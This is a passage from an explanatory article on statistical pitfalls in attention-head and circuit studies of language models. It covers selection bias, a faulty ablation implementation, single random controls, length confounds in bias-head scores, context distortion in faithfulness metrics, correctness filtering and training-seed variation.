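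### How much the held-out half corrected

The 144 heads ranked almost identically on the two halves, with a Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) of 0.974. Errors on separate prompts are independent, so the halves share only the true effects. The correlation between their scores therefore estimates the shrinkage factor, the share of a head's lead that should remain on new prompts. If the scores correlate as strongly as the rankings, selection bias was very small.

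The chosen heads' lead over the average head was $0.412 - 0.029 = 0.383$ nats on the held-out half. On the discovery half, it would have been about $0.383/0.974 = 0.393$ nats. Measuring on the discovery half would therefore have inflated the lead by about 0.01 nats, much less than the 0.06 nats between the estimate and either end of its interval. In this study, the held-out half mainly confirmed an effect that was already large.

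A rank correlation is only a rough guide to this inflation because it gives every head equal weight, and selection bias depends on the few at the top. Suppose the top five heads on one half rank 11th to 15th on the other, and the ten heads below them each move up five places. The two halves then have no top-five head in common. With $d_i$ as the change in head $i$'s rank, the correlation is still

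$$1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 750}{144 \times 20{,}735} \approx 0.998$$

Conversely, if a few heads have large effects and the rest have almost none, the weak heads may swap ranks at random and lower the correlation, even though the strong heads' scores barely change. Ranks also omit the size of the effects, so a researcher who wants to measure the inflation should compare the chosen heads' average score on the two halves.

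### An ablation that removes the wrong numbers

Huang's study began with an audit of existing code, which contained an error that no division of the prompts would have revealed. In each layer of GPT-2 small, every head produces 64 numbers per token. The layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, multiplies them by a matrix, and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the running total. If $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $W_h$ the part of the matrix that applies to it, the layer adds

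$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h$$

Ablating head $h$ means setting $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code instead set 64 of the 768 numbers in $o$ to zero after the multiplication. The matrix mixes the heads, so each number in $o$ can contain contributions from all 12.

If a layer has two heads that output the single numbers 1 and 2, the matrix turns them into $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ and $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$. Ablating the first head correctly leaves 4 and 2. The faulty version leaves 0 and 5, so it deletes part of the second head's contribution and keeps part of the first head's.

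Across the 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again shared no heads.

The faulty code would delete the same 64 positions on the discovery and held-out prompts and in every control. Some of these positions probably matter more than others, so the effects it measures could well give a stable ranking and a top five that beats its controls. The p-value would be correct, but it would describe blocks of numbers that don't correspond to heads.

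Software tests can catch the error before a researcher looks at any prompt. Huang's tests check that the ablation sets the requested head's numbers to zero before the multiplication, leaves all the others unchanged, and has no lasting effect after it is removed.

### When the control is a single draw

Many studies compare the chosen heads with a single random set, which may be unrepresentative of random sets in general. Xu found an extreme case while testing three models with about a billion active parameters each. Each prompt was a sequence of random tokens in which token A is followed by token B and A appears again at the end, so the model should predict B. Xu selected heads by how strongly they attend from the final A to B, and drew one layer-matched control set with seed 123.

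Intact Pythia 1B had an accuracy of 4.05 percent. Ablating 11 selected heads cut this to zero, while ablating the control heads instead raised it to 36.05 percent. Xu then drew eight more controls for each model.

| Accuracy, in percent | Intact model | Control with seed 123 | Average of eight other controls | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 0.65 to 28.30 |
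| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.75 to 1.95 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.85 to 15.60 |

The original control was typical in OLMo 1B and well within the range in OLMoE, but in Pythia 1B ablating it did less damage than ablating any of the other eight. Compared with that control (seed 123), the chosen heads appear to do 36 percentage points more damage. Compared with the most damaging of the other controls, they do less than one point more. Xu looked for particular heads behind the jump to 36 percent, but ablating the candidate heads separately didn't reproduce it, and leaving them out of the control set didn't eliminate it. The chosen heads still did more damage than any of the nine controls, but with only nine controls the p-value can't be below 1/10.

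Xu recommends at least five controls if the first has a large or unexpected effect, but considers one enough if its effect is small. This is risky because one small effect doesn't show that other draws would be similar. If the first seed in Pythia 1B had given 4 percent, nobody would have had a reason to draw more. Xu's main result in OLMoE also depends on a single control. Ablating the four chosen heads lowered accuracy from 4.80 percent to zero, while ablating four control heads lowered it to 1.30 percent. Xu suggests that these layers contain many related heads, but more draws would be needed to tell whether 1.30 percent is typical.

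*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* compared each of 12 chosen sets of heads with 20 layer-matched control sets. The researchers forced the heads to attend to one region of an image, and measured how much more probable the correct answer was when that region contained it than when the region contained a wrong answer. Individual control sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used one random set for comparison. None of the chosen sets did significantly better than its controls (p ≥ 0.14), even though the rankings used to choose them were very stable.

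The same heads gave a clearer result when the researchers stopped them from attending to the image at all. Random sets then had almost no effect, and two of the chosen sets scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above the average of their 250 controls. Twenty controls would not have been enough for this claim, because the lowest p-value they allow is 1/21, or 0.048, which would not be significant after correcting for 12 sets. With 250 controls, the lowest p-value is 1/251, or 0.048 after multiplying by 12.

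### Random heads that appeared to matter more

Controls can also make the chosen heads look unimportant. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) audited Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Researchers often take strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, then ablated the top heads.

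The experiment measured how well attention predicts which genes change when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The score is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't. The intact model scored 0.704.

| Heads ablated | Fall with top-ranked heads | Fall with random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

None of the falls with top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the falls with 10 and 20 random heads were significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads are "less causally important than random heads."

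The random results don't support a general comparison between the top 20 heads and random ones. Removing 50 random heads did less damage than removing 20, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which heads were drawn. In three earlier repeats with random heads, the score fell by 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0028, and only the largest fall was significant. Kendiukhov's tests compare each ablation with the intact model across 280 suppressed genes, so they show only that one particular random set did damage. A general comparison would require removing many random sets of 20 and ranking the damage from the top 20 among the results.

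The position of the heads may explain the rest. Ablating all 18 heads in layer 14 changed the score by exactly zero, as did ablating the MLPs in layers 13 to 15. Ablating the layer 8 MLP lowered it by 0.0053. The intact model's score equals the score for layer 13 attention. If Kendiukhov calculated the outcome from that layer's attention, no later head could affect it. Attention matches the regulatory database best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably in layers too late to affect the score.

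Kendiukhov checked that the interventions had an effect inside the model. Interfering with top-ranked heads changed the final output 23 times as much as interfering with the same number of random heads. Late heads could also produce this result, because they can change the output without changing attention in layer 13. Layer-matched controls would help to test this explanation. If it is correct, interfering with random heads from the same late layers should also leave the score unchanged.

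## Confounds that held-out prompts share with discovery prompts: evidence from 2025 and 2026

A random split gives both halves of the prompts about the same mix of surface features. If biased answers tend to be short, a head that responds only to length will score high on both halves.

Suppose a researcher scores each head by how differently it behaves on biased and unbiased answers, whose average lengths differ by $L$ tokens. The score of head $h$ is

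$$s_h = b_h + g_h L + \varepsilon_h$$

where $b_h$ is its response to bias, $g_h$ its response to each extra token and $\varepsilon_h$ the error from the particular sample. Two random halves share everything except the errors, so the heads' scores on them have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(b_h + g_h L)}{\text{Var}(b_h + g_h L) + \sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors. Now suppose that no head responds to bias at all. If the length effects $g_h L$ have a standard deviation of 0.5 across heads and the errors one of 0.1, the correlation is still $0.25/0.26 = 0.96$. More prompts would bring it even closer to 1, and a paired test would give a smaller p-value, but the heads would still have nothing to do with bias.

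### Bias heads and the length of the answer

In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam audited a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias. The method uses prompts that have a model choose between two groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if the model picks a group and as fair if it declines or hedges. Each head is scored separately for its contribution to unfair and fair answers. The "bias heads" are those that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and Alam found ten in Qwen-2.5-7B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B.

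The differences between the two scores across all heads form a map of where the supposed bias lies. The map's split-half reliability, the agreement between maps from two random halves of the answers, was 0.950 in Qwen and 0.959 in Llama. This reliability fell to about zero when Alam shuffled the labels, so the maps reflected something real about the answers.

To find out what the first map measured, Alam made a second map from the same answers, ignoring the labels and comparing long answers with short ones. The two maps correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Of the ten heads that scored highest for unfairness, nine in Qwen and eight in Llama were among the ten that scored lowest for length. This is because naming a group takes fewer words than declining politely.

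Other checks also agreed with the length explanation. The correlation in Qwen was still −0.725 when Alam used only answers given without step-by-step reasoning, and scoring only the first 12 tokens of each answer made little difference in itself. But length alone predicted the label well in all these data. The checks could hardly have contradicted the length explanation, because the data had too few long unfair answers and short fair ones to separate the effect of length from that of fairness.

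Alam then created those missing combinations, apparently in Qwen only. The model answered the same 60 questions under four prompts, two of which were new. One new prompt asked for a choice with a detailed explanation, and the other asked for a single short sentence. The ten heads stayed the same, so the new answers were not used to choose them.

Before running the experiment, Alam predicted that the heads would follow length. The correlation between the score and length would have an absolute value above 0.5, even after controlling for the label. The correlation between the score and the label would be close to zero and would disappear after controlling for length. The two predictions about length held, and the two about the label failed.

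Over all four prompts together, the score correlated with length at −0.758. The correlations within each prompt were very different.

| Prompt | Correlation of the heads' score with length | Correlation with the unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

Length explained only 1 percent of the score's variance among the one-sentence answers. That figure alone is limited evidence against a length confound, because those answers averaged 10 tokens with a standard deviation below 6, so length varied too little to explain much. The score still followed the label among these answers, which is more useful evidence because length was nearly constant and can't have produced that correlation.

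The differences between prompts are also evidence against length as the explanation. The score tended to be high for the one-sentence answers and for the step-by-step answers, which averaged about 384 tokens, but low for the detailed explanations, which were in between at about 165 tokens. An effect that rises or falls steadily with length can't produce that pattern.

The choice of prompt explained 64 percent of the variance overall. Length and the label together explained 52 percent, and adding the prompt raised this to 78 percent. The prompts differ in wording, instruction position and answer format, so the experiment can't show which of these matters.

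It also leaves open whether the heads respond to bias. Among the one-sentence answers, the unfair label coincided with the mention of a social group in 59 of 60 cases. This is partly by definition, because the labelling program marks an answer unfair only if it finds a group's name. Most of the fair answers named neither group, using phrases like "not determined by gender". The heads might therefore respond to a word such as "women" instead of to an unfair judgement. A thousand more answers of this kind would include only a few that could distinguish the two explanations.

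Researchers can break the link between a suspected confound and the label by changing the confound directly, as Alam did with length. The group names need a different kind of data. Alam suggests, among other things, comparing the probabilities that the model gives to fixed candidate answers, and researchers could write these answers so that the fair and unfair versions name the same groups. Some other methods use pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, which equalises length but makes the label coincide almost perfectly with that word.

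Ablating the selected heads didn't reduce bias either, even though their scores were reliable. When Alam ablated them and tested the models on 80 new questions, more answers changed from fair to unfair than from unfair to fair in every usable test. The test could detect an effect, because ablating heads that scored high for fair answers instead turned 8 answers in Qwen and 13 in Llama from fair to unfair, and none from unfair to fair.

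### Stable rankings under different definitions

The shared feature can also be part of how the score is defined. Researchers who look for "visual heads" in models that process images and text usually rank heads by their attention to the part of an image that a question asks about. They have to choose how to phrase the question, which images to use and whether to measure attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or those of the answer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* compares all 12 combinations of two kinds of question, these three attention sources and two collections of images in Qwen3-VL-8B.

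| What changed between two rankings | Heads shared among the top 100, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the random half of the data | | 96–99 |
| Images (comic panels or photographs) | 84 | 78–91 |
| Kind of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

A hundred heads are about 9 percent of the model's total, so two random lists of 100 would share about nine heads. An overlap of 49 is well above that, but half of the heads still depend on a choice that a paper may mention only briefly. Held-out data wouldn't reveal this, since even replacing comics with photographs leaves most of the list unchanged.

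The researchers hid the image from the chosen heads to test which definitions pick heads that the model relies on. They scored each set of heads by how much the probability of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions about photographs fell, minus the fall for an unrelated photograph. Heads found from the question's tokens scored 0.083 higher on average than those found from the last token.

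A further test helps explain the difference. For one set of heads identified from the question's tokens, hiding the image only while the model processed the question and answer options had as large an effect (0.140) as hiding it throughout (0.126). Hiding it only at the last token had no effect. These heads evidently use the image before the last token, so attention at that token is a poor indicator of their role.

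The researchers also used a deliberately shifted test set of eight benchmarks that shared no images or prompts with the discovery data. Hiding the image from the four sets of heads found from question tokens produced effects of 0.14 to 0.23, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for random heads. This is better evidence than a test on another random half of the data, because an effect that depended on comic panels or on one phrasing would probably have disappeared.

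On the same benchmarks, forcing the chosen heads to attend to a particular region also worked better than forcing random heads to do so. But each set had only one random control, so the advantage could be due to which random heads were drawn.

### Held-out prompts under the same ablation

An ablation can also be a confound, because researchers apply the same ablation to the held-out prompts and the discovery prompts. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this "context distortion" and argue that a circuit can have a high faithfulness score because it happens to work well with the altered inputs.

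Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. In one experiment, they ran each of four search methods 30 times on each of four tasks that earlier researchers had studied in pretrained models, including the two-name and greater-than tasks. They measured faithfulness by how close the circuit's predicted probabilities were to the full model's on 100 validation prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. For the greater-than task, they counted valid answers instead.

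A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the second set. The table gives the share of misranked pairs, with the average loss in test performance among those pairs in brackets.

| Search method | Replacements from other prompts | Replacement by zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |
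| Conmy and colleagues' algorithm | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
| Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |

If faithfulness had no relation to test performance, it would misrank about half of the pairs that aren't tied. The rates in the middle column are well below that, and the losses are mostly small. Each of the 100 prompts changes the score by one percentage point, so many of these pairs are close to ties, and another 100 prompts might change which circuit does worse. The two measures can also disagree harmlessly, because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer when two options are nearly equal.

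Some losses are too large for that explanation. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping some components of a published circuit for others. On the greater-than task with zero ablation, 53 percent of pairs were misranked, with an average loss of 25.5 points. But the final test always used replacements from other prompts, so the disagreement partly reflects the difference between the two kinds of ablation. It doesn't show that zero ablation gives the wrong answer about the mechanism, and the researchers note that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism.

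Changing the metric didn't solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the search methods, all three metrics tested ranked the worse circuit higher. The loss was at least five points in 144 of these.

To test whether the replaced signals were responsible, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits, half of them from small models with known mechanisms. The circuits in each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in test performance, and faithfulness misranked them on both the validation and the test prompts, so fresh prompts did not correct the mistake. The researchers then restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring signals at about 5 percent of the possible places was enough.

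This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals, but weaker evidence that distortion caused the mistake, because the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair. If the same search reversed correct rankings nearly as often, the result would mainly show that close rankings are fragile.

Geng and colleagues don't offer a replacement for faithfulness, and isolating a circuit without disturbing it remains an open problem. Researchers can still check whether a circuit keeps its advantage under several kinds of ablation, and they can use test prompts with a different structure. In this study, the validation and test prompts for the two-name task listed the names in the same order, so the test couldn't detect a circuit that works only for that order.

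### Keeping only the prompts that the model gets right

Many studies discard prompts that the model answers incorrectly. This can be sensible, since a failed attempt may reveal little about how the model succeeds. But if researchers filter the prompts before splitting them, both halves are drawn from the same selected population, and agreement between them doesn't show whether the result holds for the discarded prompts.

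*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured the effect of such a filter. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and "faithfulness" here means the answer depends on that reasoning. Pan and Pan gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. The main run tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems.

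| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem right | 299 | 216 |
| Original problem wrong | 208 | 277 |

The model responded correctly to the change in 507 of the 1,000 problems, or 50.7 percent. Among the 515 problems it had originally solved, it did so in 299, or 58.1 percent. Keeping only the originally solved problems raises the rate by 7.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.3 to 10.4.

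The gap follows from a short calculation. Let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be the same for the changed problem. The average of $A$ among the problems with $C = 1$ is $\mathbb{E}[AC]/P(C=1)$, so the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[AC]}{P(C=1)} - \mathbb{E}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}$$

In the example, the covariance is $0.299 - 0.507 \times 0.515 = 0.038$, and dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074. The filter makes no difference if $A$ and $C$ are uncorrelated, or if the model is right every time.

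A positive covariance isn't surprising here, because the model solved the changed problem from scratch and an easy problem is likely to be easy in both versions. Pan and Pan attribute 42.8 percent of the gap to differences between problems with different numbers of changeable steps, and the rest remains unexplained. The gap ranged from 1.6 to 7.4 points across the four models that made mistakes, but the intervals for two included zero. The gap also shrank in every model when the researchers left out missing or unreadable answers instead of counting them as wrong.

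The study concerns written reasoning, but the formula also holds for ablation effects. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of prompts, and ablating a head has an effect of 0.5 nats on those prompts and 0.1 on the others. The average effect over all prompts is then 0.42 nats, but a study that keeps only the correct prompts would report 0.5 on both its discovery and evaluation sets. That figure is accurate only for prompts the model gets right. In Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small was right on 199 of 200 prompts, so such a filter would have made almost no difference.

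Filtering prompts by their results after the ablation is more dangerous, because the ablation then affects which prompts remain. In one of Alam's tests, ablating heads in Llama left 25 of 80 answers impossible to classify, many more than usual. Among the other 55, 58 percent were unfair, compared with 71 percent before the ablation. If all 25 unclassifiable answers had been unfair, the share would still have been 71 percent. Alam therefore excluded the result, which would otherwise have looked like a reduction in bias.

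The remedy is to report the filter, how many prompts passed it and, where possible, the result with and without it. Pan and Pan recommend using every case whenever the outcome can be measured for all of them. An ablation study can usually measure the outcome for every prompt, because the logits are available whether or not the model answers correctly.

### Models trained from other seeds

Splitting the prompts cannot show whether a result is an accident of one model's training, because every prompt goes through the same model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared models that differ only in their training seed to examine how much such accidents matter. The Pythia models are available in nine such versions at each of several sizes, and Trott used four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters.

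The study looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token. For each version at 16 points in training, Trott measured every head's average attention to that token in ten English stories and tracked the highest value. In all four sizes, this maximum began to rise sharply after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Over all of training, the curves of two versions of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99.

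That number alone overstates the agreement, because any two curves that start near zero, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. Even curves from models of different sizes correlated at 0.95. The timing of the rise is more informative. It varied little between seeds, but larger models tended to develop these heads slightly earlier and with a higher peak.

The heads' locations were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. A transformer's design doesn't give any particular head within a layer a fixed role, so a claim about what a particular numbered head does can't be expected to hold in a version trained with a different seed.

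Whether a finding carries over therefore depends on the claim being made. Trott distinguishes five ways that components in different models can be similar: they can do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or have similar weights. The experiment tested only depth and timing. It measured attention without ablation, so it can't establish that these heads do the same job in every version.

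The remedy is to study more models. If a mechanism appears in all nine versions, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit on its frequency among models trained the same way is 72 percent. The limit applies only to other seeds, because the nine versions share their design and training data.

A pattern that holds in several models can fail in one with a different design. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, hiding the image from heads found at the last token had almost no effect in Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers repeated the search in five other models. The effect was at most 0.024 in four of them but 0.223 in Qwen3.5-9B, about as large as for heads found from the question or the answer.

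Most published models come from a single training run, so researchers often can't test other seeds. Trott points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as exceptions. When only one run is available, researchers can repeat the study on related models or limit the claim to the model they examined.
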